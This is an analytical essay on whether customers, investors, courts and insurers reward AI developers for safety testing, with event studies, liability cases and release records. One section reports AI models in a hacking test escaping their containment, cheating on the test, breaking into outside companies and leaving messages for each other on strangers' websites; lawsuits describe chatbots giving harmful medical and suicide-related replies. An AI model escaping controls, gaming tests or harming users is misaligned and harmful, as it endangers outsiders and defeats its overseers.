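These percentages sound dramatic because deleting an app is rare. If one user in 5,000 deletes ChatGPT on a normal day, a fourfold increase means one in 1,250 did so. Many of those people may have kept their accounts, and the figures cover only a few days. Some were probably protesting against the Trump administration more than against anything ChatGPT did, and Anthropic had already drawn attention with a Super Bowl advertisement earlier that month. Even so, the episode shows that users can switch easily when they want to. They heard about OpenAI's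 agreement at once, understood it without technical knowledge and had an obvious alternative. Users rarely have any of these advantages when a company skips a safety evaluation.

### What business buyers reward

Anthropic lost a customer in the same dispute. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and the government turned against the company over limits that Anthropic considered a matter of safety. A large buyer can punish caution as well as carelessness, depending on what it wants the AI for.

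Private businesses usually have more reason to want a predictable product. Moreira Tomei and colleagues express this as a risk-adjusted value, *E(X) − λσ(X)*. *E(X)* is the average gain a buyer expects from an AI system, *σ(X)* measures how much that gain could vary, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes the uncertainty. Suppose an insurer expects an AI system to bring in $10 million, with a standard deviation of $6 million. If *λ* is 0.5, the system is worth $7 million to the insurer. A more reliable system with an expected gain of only $9.5 million and a standard deviation of $2 million is worth $8.5 million, so the insurer would pay up to $1.5 million more for it.

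In this formula, *E(X)* includes harm to third parties only if the buyer is fined or sued for it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that *λ* tends to be low when excitement about AI is high, which makes businesses more willing to buy risky systems.

Some business buyers have insisted on protection. In May 2023, Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. That August, OpenAI launched a version for large businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. Samsung's ban can't fully explain this, since OpenAI had made a similar promise to software developers in March, but companies with secrets to protect were clearly a market worth pursuing. The danger in this case was to the buyers themselves, and a promise in a contract could address most of it.

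It is much less certain whether a reputation for safety wins contracts. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer, overtook OpenAI in Menlo Ventures' figures for business use, but Menlo gave Claude's popularity for writing software as a main reason. A better test would compare bids for similar contracts in which buyers scored safety separately from performance, or track a supplier's sales before and after an independent audit. Good public evidence of either kind is scarce.

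Audits and security reviews may also reward safety only up to a point. If a bank requires every supplier to pass a security audit, a supplier that passes easily gains nothing over one that barely passes unless the bank also compares their scores. Buyers would find that comparison difficult. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) points out that nobody consistently tracks AI incidents or what they cost, even though badly managed AI agents have knocked major service providers offline and caused losses for their customers too.

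### How an event study works

Researchers can estimate what an incident costs a company from its share price, without waiting for sales figures. The price depends on what investors expect the company to earn, so it should fall if they expect lost customers, fines or lawsuits. But share prices also move every day for other reasons, which makes the effect of an incident harder to isolate.

An event study is an attempt to separate an incident's effect on a company's share price from other influences. The researcher uses past data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market and its industry, then predicts its return on the day of the incident. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. In the simplest version, it equals *R − (a + bM)*, where *R* is the share's return that day, *M* is the market's return, and *a* and *b* are estimated from the past data.

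Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, so the share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. On the day of an incident the market rises by 0.5%, which predicts a rise of 0.6% for the share. If the share falls by 1.4% instead, its abnormal return is −2%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $1 billion. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or investors can take time to react.

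The prediction goes wrong if the incident also moves the rest of the market. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Intel, which announced in July 2020 that its next generation of chips would be delayed. Intel's shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose. A prediction based on an industry index that includes AMD would then have Intel rising too, which makes its fall look worse than it was. AI news can also affect companies in other industries. When Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

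The opposite error may matter more for AI safety. If one company's accident makes investors nervous about all AI companies, the index falls. If this turned the market's 0.5% rise in the example above into a 0.5% fall, the share's predicted return would be −0.6% and its abnormal return only −0.8%, so the study would miss more than half of the damage. An event study is therefore most likely to underestimate the worst accidents, which frighten investors about the whole industry.

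### A caution from research on cyberattacks

Researchers have run event studies on cyberattacks since 2003, and for a long time most agreed that attacks reduce a company's value. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, tested this on 119 North American companies that suffered cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. Over the three days around the news, their shares lost an average of 0.89% more than predicted. By the usual statistical test, a loss this large would almost never happen by chance.

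The usual significance test makes two assumptions that don't hold here. It treats each attack as independent, but the attacked companies resemble each other, so their shares tend to move together. It also assumes that share prices are no more volatile around an attack than at other times. Correcting for both problems made the average loss statistically insignificant.

Even a small correlation between results can make a study overstate the evidence for a loss if it treats them as independent. Suppose a study has 100 incidents with an average loss of 0.9%, and individual results have a standard deviation of 3%. If the results are independent, the standard error (the typical error in the average) is 0.3%, so the loss is three times the standard error, above the threshold of about two that researchers usually use. If each pair of results has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises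 to 0.73%, and the same loss could easily be chance.

The best estimate of the average loss is still 0.89%, so this doesn't prove that cyberattacks cost companies nothing. Some kinds of attack also stood out after the correction. In the later version of the study, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues report average losses of 1.3% (about $1.9 billion) for data breaches and 5.2% for health companies. They found no clear effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand money. They made many comparisons, by attack type, industry, year and news source, so one or two could stand out by luck.

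The result for data breaches is plausible, though, because a breach exposes information about customers, so the people harmed can take their business elsewhere. Maréchal and colleagues cite earlier work by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales after a breach.

### What AI incidents do to share prices

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% for five American financial companies. This is the largest effect in the research on AI, but it comes from the smallest sample. With only five companies, one large loss can dominate the average. If one company lost 80%, the other four would need to lose only about 6% each to produce the same result. The companies with AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and higher bankruptcy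 risk than companies without them, so some may have been in trouble already. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

The financial case for testing depends heavily on whether an incident costs a company closer to 1% or 20% of its value. The developer in the eight-week example is worth $2 billion, so a fall of 0.89% would cost its owners about $18 million. A $160 million test would have to prevent nine such incidents to pay for itself. If an incident cost 21% of the company's value, or about $420 million, the test would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one incident by 38 percentage points, which is still much more than the three points in the example.

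Investors may also react before an incident happens. Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. One explanation is that investors had partly allowed for it. If they think there is a 20% chance of an incident that would cost a company $1 billion, its shares should already be worth $200 million less, and the incident would take off only the remaining $800 million. In that case, disclosure makes part of the loss come earlier but doesn't reduce the total. Other possible explanations are that companies that disclose risks are better run, or that investors trust them more. The first explanation requires investors to learn something from the disclosure, but Alfi and Cone describe the language in company filings as mostly generic.

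Many AI developers have had no share price to study. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, about three-quarters involved no company registered with the American securities regulator. OpenAI, which was private, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

On February 8, 2023, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion, after an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, turned out to contain a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake harmed nobody, and the loss had little to do with safety. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors probably took the error as a sign that Google was behind. If so, the fall would have encouraged Google to move faster, although it also gave the company a reason to check its chatbot's answers.

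AI stocks fell in September 2026 after Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, an index of American chip companies fell by 6% during trading on September 14, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%. Prices partly recovered. At the close, Nvidia was down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq index 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

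The most likely explanation for the losses is that much of the value of these companies depends on AI developing quickly, so their shareholders lose money when developers slow down for any reason, including safety. The biggest losers included companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and analysts talked mainly about what would happen if AI companies spent less. Investors might instead have been afraid of the dangers the three men described. They were also already worried about the industry's debts, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank.

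### Visible embarrassment and hidden risk

Companies worry about their reputations. According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational damage as a risk of using AI, more than cite any other AI risk. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, without waiting for a court or a regulator. Reputational pressure is fast and inexpensive, and it can work even if few customers leave. Financial measures alone, such as a fall in users or share price, will miss cases in which a company fixes a problem because it fears such a fall.

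However, developers' reputations suffer only from failures that people can see and understand. The flattering replies and Bard's mistake about the telescope were easy to share as screenshots. A chatbot that praises a silly business plan embarrasses its developer within hours. A developer that responds only to embarrassment could become very good at avoiding awkward answers and still release a model with a hidden dangerous ability. Grok is harder to explain, because its failure was just as visible and its use still grew.

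Outsiders can sometimes expose a hidden fault. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had since narrowed the gap. Their programs also made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women than those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity helped.

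The researchers could run that audit from outside the companies with a set of photographs, anyone could understand the result, and a company could retake the test to show that it had fixed the problem. Customers would need a similar test before they could reward a developer for removing a dangerous ability they had never seen.

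## Records of harm, lawsuits and insurance: who pays

A developer may have to pay for a hidden danger through lawsuits, fines or higher insurance premiums, even if its customers never notice the danger. If these costs are large, we would expect companies to warn their investors about them, victims to win money in court, and insurers to charge careless companies more. The records on all three are incomplete, and nobody has added up what AI has cost the people it harmed or how much of that its developers paid.

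### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the standard of financial materiality, a company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Harm to others counts only if it could also cost the company money. Some people want to add impact materiality, which would require a company to disclose harm to others even if the company never loses money from it.

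Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to look for AI harms that companies don't expect to pay for. They collected 9,001 incidents, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, from three public databases. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. An AI model sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and a second model and a human coder checked samples of its work. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's warnings before the incident with those in its next filing.

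In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet warned of that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet never warned of that type of risk.

Companies gave no warning before or after half of the 1,901 incidents. They named the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. These harms are damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Companies warned in advance of 1% of the harms to society, while a simulation suggested they would have warned of about 29% if warnings were unrelated to the kind of harm.

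The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With 7 broad categories instead of 24, the share of harms to society that companies never warned about falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then also counts as a warning about damage to public information. The share of system failures they never warned about stays at 33%. The gap is real, but it could be much smaller than the headline figures.

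This is only indirect evidence that outsiders bear the cost, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies wrote, not what they paid. A company may omit a harm because the harm costs it nothing, because the cost is small relative to the company's size, or because its lawyers did a poor job. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72, even though some of these incidents involved injured workers or dissatisfied users, who can cost a company money.

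A company's warning about an AI risk doesn't show that it paid for any harm. Companies started warning about a new type of AI risk 972 times, and 94% of these warnings came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year. Most companies seem to have been responding to general concern about AI, not to their own losses. As warnings became more common, the share of incidents without one fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the warnings still almost entirely left out harms to society.

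The databases also depend on news reports, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed. The comparison leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices, which would be a more direct test. Still, we would expect this pattern if companies warn about harms that someone can make them pay for. Discrimination and breaches of privacy, whose victims can complain or sue, fall in between, with warnings for a little under half of the incidents.

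### Harm that nobody can sue over

In principle, a stranger injured by an AI system can sue its developer. American tort law, which covers most claims for injury, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt other people or their property. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that many kinds of AI harm will rarely lead to a successful claim.

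Suppose fraudsters use an AI model to steal $20 each from 5 million people. The total loss is $100 million, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine small claims, but the victims first have to know what happened to them. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

Proving the cause is harder still. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a bank's customers suffer 100 scams a month, and the number rises to 140 after a new AI model comes out. If the model caused the increase, it was responsible for 40 of the 140 scams, so each victim can show only a 29% chance that it caused their loss. The developer would win all 140 cases and pay nothing. If the number had risen to 220, the chance would be 55%, and the developer might have to compensate all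 220 victims, including the 100 who would have lost their money anyway.

Several companies may also share the blame. One might train the model, another adapt it, and a third build the app that someone uses to commit a crime. Courts often excuse a company if it couldn't have foreseen the crime. That defence is harder for AI developers to use, because they have warned publicly that people could misuse their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and states may reach different answers about AI.

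Lawsuits can't address some harms. If AI-written disinformation makes people trust the news less, nobody has a medical bill or a damaged house to show a judge.

These obstacles multiply. If 50% of the victims of a $100 million harm realise that AI caused it, 10% of those sue and 40% of those win, the developer pays for 2% of the harm, or $2 million. In the eight-week example, the developer bore 20% of the harm it caused, which was still too little to make it run the test.

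Lawmakers can remove some of the obstacles. Illinois, for example, lets people sue a company that collects data about their faces without consent, even if they haven't lost any money. Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $650 million to settle such a claim. Eight months after a court approved the settlement, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition. Other pressures may have contributed to the shutdown, but a harm spread over many people can become expensive for a company when the law lets each of them sue.

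### Victims with names and chat logs

The lawsuits over chatbots avoid several of these problems. Each has an identifiable victim and a serious injury, and often a written record of what the AI told its user.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan to reduce her dose to zero and advised her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They also point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice is weaker. Copyright owners sue readily, so a company worried about lawsuits might well be strictest about copyright. But OpenAI could also have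 had a good reason for the difference, since medical information helps many people.

Even with a chat log, the two sides of a lawsuit can disagree about what caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes any harm to Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI nevertheless introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. The case was widely publicized, so OpenAI may have been responding to worried parents and regulators as much as to the threat of damages.

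People harmed by a chatbot's user have sued too. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the killer's account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but didn't tell the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits from survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district. The plaintiffs say two OpenAI employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so.

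In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, that ChatGPT is a service and not a "product" under product liability law, and that the right to free speech protects chatbot conversations. If courts accept the last two arguments, developers will be much better protected from many kinds of lawsuits. On December 17, the judge will hear OpenAI's request to move the dispute to British Columbia and a newspaper publisher's request to unseal the records. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

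The Tumbler Ridge case relies heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring. If OpenAI had never checked the account, the victims would have had less evidence that it knew about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may avoid investigating or recording risks for this reason. They suggest lawmakers could require companies to keep such records, or treat them as evidence of care.

State governments can bring cases that individual victims can't. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in their complaints. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, a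 legal term for endangering the community's health or safety. These claims let a state act on behalf of many people, including those who would never sue.

The eight states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. Florida asked in September for an order halting work on new models without independent safeguards and approval. A federal judge had sent Florida's case back to state court earlier that month (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). By early December no court had decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of the nine state cases.

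Such cases can become very expensive. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with most states over child safety, but Florida and New Mexico rejected it. Many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, although the products differ and OpenAI may win. The suits give developers a strong reason to protect children and users in crisis, but a much weaker reason to prevent kinds of harm that have never happened.

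### When a safety test endangers strangers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

Anthropic then searched its records of about 141,000 cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models had escaped to cheat on their test, while Anthropic found no sign that its models were cheating. Anthropic's models were looking for fictional targets, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. The first of these three break-ins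 happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor the affected companies noticed until July. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

Customers had little to do with any of this, and the people at risk were outsiders. Two of the models' makers were doing work that is supposed to make AI safer. The eight-week example assumed that a test can only reduce harm, but a badly isolated test can also cause it. Suppose the developer's test has a 10% chance of doing $50 million of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $5 million, so the test is still well worth running, and better isolation is worth up to $5 million. But a developer that bears a fifth of the damage would spend at most $1 million on it.

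Hugging Face would be in a fairly strong position to sue, because it detected the break-in and OpenAI has admitted responsibility. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said a mainstream security company could face lawsuits after mistakes like Anthropic's. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into couldn't have sued at first, because they didn't know about the break-ins. OpenAI's agents also left messages for each other on other people's websites, including a chemistry teacher's. Clearing up a few messages may take the teacher an hour, which is too little to justify a lawsuit.

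Both companies disclosed incidents that might otherwise have stayed secret, so they had some motive besides avoiding liability. Florida has since cited the Hugging Face incident in its request to stop OpenAI from developing new models, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). If lawyers mostly use disclosures against the companies that make them, other companies may be less willing to look for incidents.

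### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful developers less. But insurance could also lead developers to take less care because someone else will pay for an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. The result depends on whether the insurer checks what the developer is doing and adjusts the price.

Trout reports that insurance brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations, even though few of the policies mention AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. A company with such cover can pay the people it harms, but an insurer that hasn't thought about AI is unlikely to charge less for a well-tested model.

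Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers also avoid risks for which they have no data, so these exclusions don't prove that AI is especially dangerous. They may encourage a rich company to be more careful, because it has to pay for its own accidents, but if the company is small, its victims may get nothing.

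Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering one through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025. It covers legal claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than it did at an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Trout's employer sells insurance to companies whose AI agents pass an audit. Both arrangements give safety evaluations direct commercial value, as supporters of markets hope, but the policies mostly cover faults that a company's customers would notice anyway.

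Disasters are mostly uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He says they also limit the payment for any one claim. If a policy pays at most $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million for all of them together. This limit matters for AI because a single fault in a popular model can affect thousands of businesses at once.

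The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 3% of the $10 billion disaster in the eight-week example. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover for this kind of risk. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets worth hundreds of billions, so they could pay that much themselves. Insurance would add more to the resources of smaller developers, which are more likely to be judgment-proof.

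### Making developers pay for more of the harm

Trout proposes a legal duty to insure, but only for a few leading developers and against catastrophes. Insurance already covers small accidents, and requiring developers to buy cheap, shallow policies could create moral hazard without bringing much supervision from insurers. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. It could learn from every developer's near misses and fund safety research, whereas competing insurers might win customers by charging too little or asking too few questions. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because that would be self-insurance.

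The insurer would still have to set a price for something that has never happened. In the eight-week example, correctly priced insurance made the $160 million test worthwhile by saving the developer $300 million in premiums. If the insurer thinks the danger is a fifth of its actual size, the saving falls to $60 million and the developer skips the test. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may refuse to cover such uncertain risks, and that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers supervise their customers.

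*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer goes bankrupt, the others should pay whatever it can't. The proposal is based on the system American states use for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help cover a failed rival's obligations. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is.

Suppose the developer in the example is worth $2 billion and has four rivals with equal shares. If it causes a $10 billion disaster, it and each rival pay $2 billion. The test still saves the developer an expected $60 million, and it now saves each rival the same amount. The developer would need another $100 million for testing to be worthwhile. No rival would pay that much alone, but if each contributed $30 million, all five companies would be better off. Friedman therefore expects developers to monitor each other and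 agree on safety practices, and suggests exempting these agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

A developer could become more reckless if its rivals share the bill. Friedman replies that the rivals would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, and that the public already pays when a company can't. It is less clear how to measure each company's riskiness. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and AI revenue, among other measures, but these reflect a company's size better than its caution. Rivals might also demand extra testing just to slow a competitor down. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme does nothing about harms that never lead to a successful lawsuit.

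The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. Suppose a break-in during a test does $2 million of damage, but 1 in 1,000 such break-ins would do $50 billion. The court could add $50 million for the risk of the larger loss, so the company would pay for that risk while it still had the money. But a judge or jury would need to estimate the 1-in-1,000 chance, and American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour.

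Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should play a secondary role, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Courts usually act after the harm, and a case can take years. Liability also does little to restrain a company that wrongly believes its model is safe, and such a company may be the most eager to release its model. A regulator can require every developer to take the same precautions, whatever each believes about its own model.

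They would still keep both liability and regulation. Judges can respond to a new kind of accident without waiting for new legislation, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Liability can also encourage a developer to do more than the rules require, because following them doesn't normally guarantee a win in court. Some lawmakers may want to offer that guarantee to developers who meet a safety standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise caution, because developers would then have less reason to improve on the standard while safety methods are still immature.

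## What developers' release records show

A developer that expects a rival to launch soon has a reason to cut its testing short, as economic models of a race predict. Developers rarely publish when testing began and ended, so it is hard to tell whether they do this. Journalists, former employees and lawyers have described several rushed releases, and developers have announced several delays.

### What would count as evidence

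The best evidence would be a log for each model showing when the final version was ready, when testers got it, when they finished and when the company released it. If testing took ten weeks when no rival was about to launch and three weeks whenever one was, competition would be the likely reason for the difference.

Without such logs, researchers must rely on indirect signs, most of which could have an innocent explanation. Testing may take less time because the company has automated it. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and known risks, may come late because staff were slow to write it. A company may loosen its safety framework because a rival has moved ahead, or because it has learned that the old rules didn't work. Releasing a model before its tests are finished is harder to excuse, since the results can no longer affect the decision to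 release it.

The sources also differ in how far a reader can check them. Anyone can compare two dated versions of a company's policy. An anonymous employee may know much more than the policy reveals, but may also have seen only part of the company or have a grudge against it. A complaint in a lawsuit gives one side's version of events.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post cited anonymous insiders who said that the safety team had been under pressure to finish its main tests in one week, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete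 the tests, though it wasn't the best way to do them.

The two sides therefore agree that the testing was rushed but disagree about whether that made it inadequate. The Post's sources didn't prove that Google was the reason for the rush. The parents of Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over his death, allege that Sam Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google. OpenAI is contesting the lawsuit. If the parents prove their allegation, this will be the clearest known case of a rival's plans shortening a safety evaluation.

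More time for testing might not have prevented the harms that later led to lawsuits. The tests covered abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The families suing OpenAI mostly complain about how the chatbot treated people in distress, and another month of the same tests might well not have revealed it.

### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had recently given testers only days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called the change reckless.

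OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A week later, when the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

Some public documents support the Financial Times story. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, which confirms the story's starting point. A few days after the story, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model and said it had done the work in a relatively short time.

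The comparison still exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent the six months fixing GPT-4 as well as testing it, while the "days" are how long some testers had with a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI also knew less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from later models, and by 2025 it had a set of tests it could rerun on each new model.

But automation may not make up for all the lost time. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the testing. To find the same abilities in a week, they would have to work almost nine times as fast. Automated tests can provide that speed for problems testers already know how to look for, but probably not for problems nobody has thought of.

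By 2026, developers were using their newest models inside the company for months before release, and these models could do harm before any customer saw them. In September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that such models hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into other companies. There can be a good reason to leave safeguards off, since a test of hacking ability won't reveal much if they make the model refuse. But a developer that tests a model thoroughly before release could still have used it carelessly internally for months.

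### System cards that came late or not at all

The dates of system cards are public. In 2024 and 2025, several important products came out without one.

| Product | Developer | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | Almost three months later |
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2, 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | About three weeks later |
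| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 9, 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google said it had already tested the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and would publish a report when the model became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. After Grok 4 came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI hadn't published the results.

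Even if these explanations are all true, millions of people can use an "experimental" model, and a developer that decides which of its models count as frontier models can avoid publishing a card for any of them. In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models.

When a card is late, customers can't compare the model's tests with a rival's during the busiest weeks of the launch, when many of them choose a model. The testing itself may still have been done on time. Journalists noticed the five products in the table because something was missing, and OpenAI and Anthropic published cards on the day of release for many other models in the same period. The table therefore shows that developers sometimes launch first and report later, but not how often.

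### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written that a competitor's behavior can change their own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it responds to them. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

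The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. Many of the people OpenAI turns away will use the other model. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 90%, its safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's, and the change might add little to the total danger.

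Every developer can reason in the same way, and each can be right that its own step matters little. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, but the least careful developer helps to set that limit. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it, and The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. OpenAI has since added a separate document on its legal duties, but says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 similarly said that the company's adoption of the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

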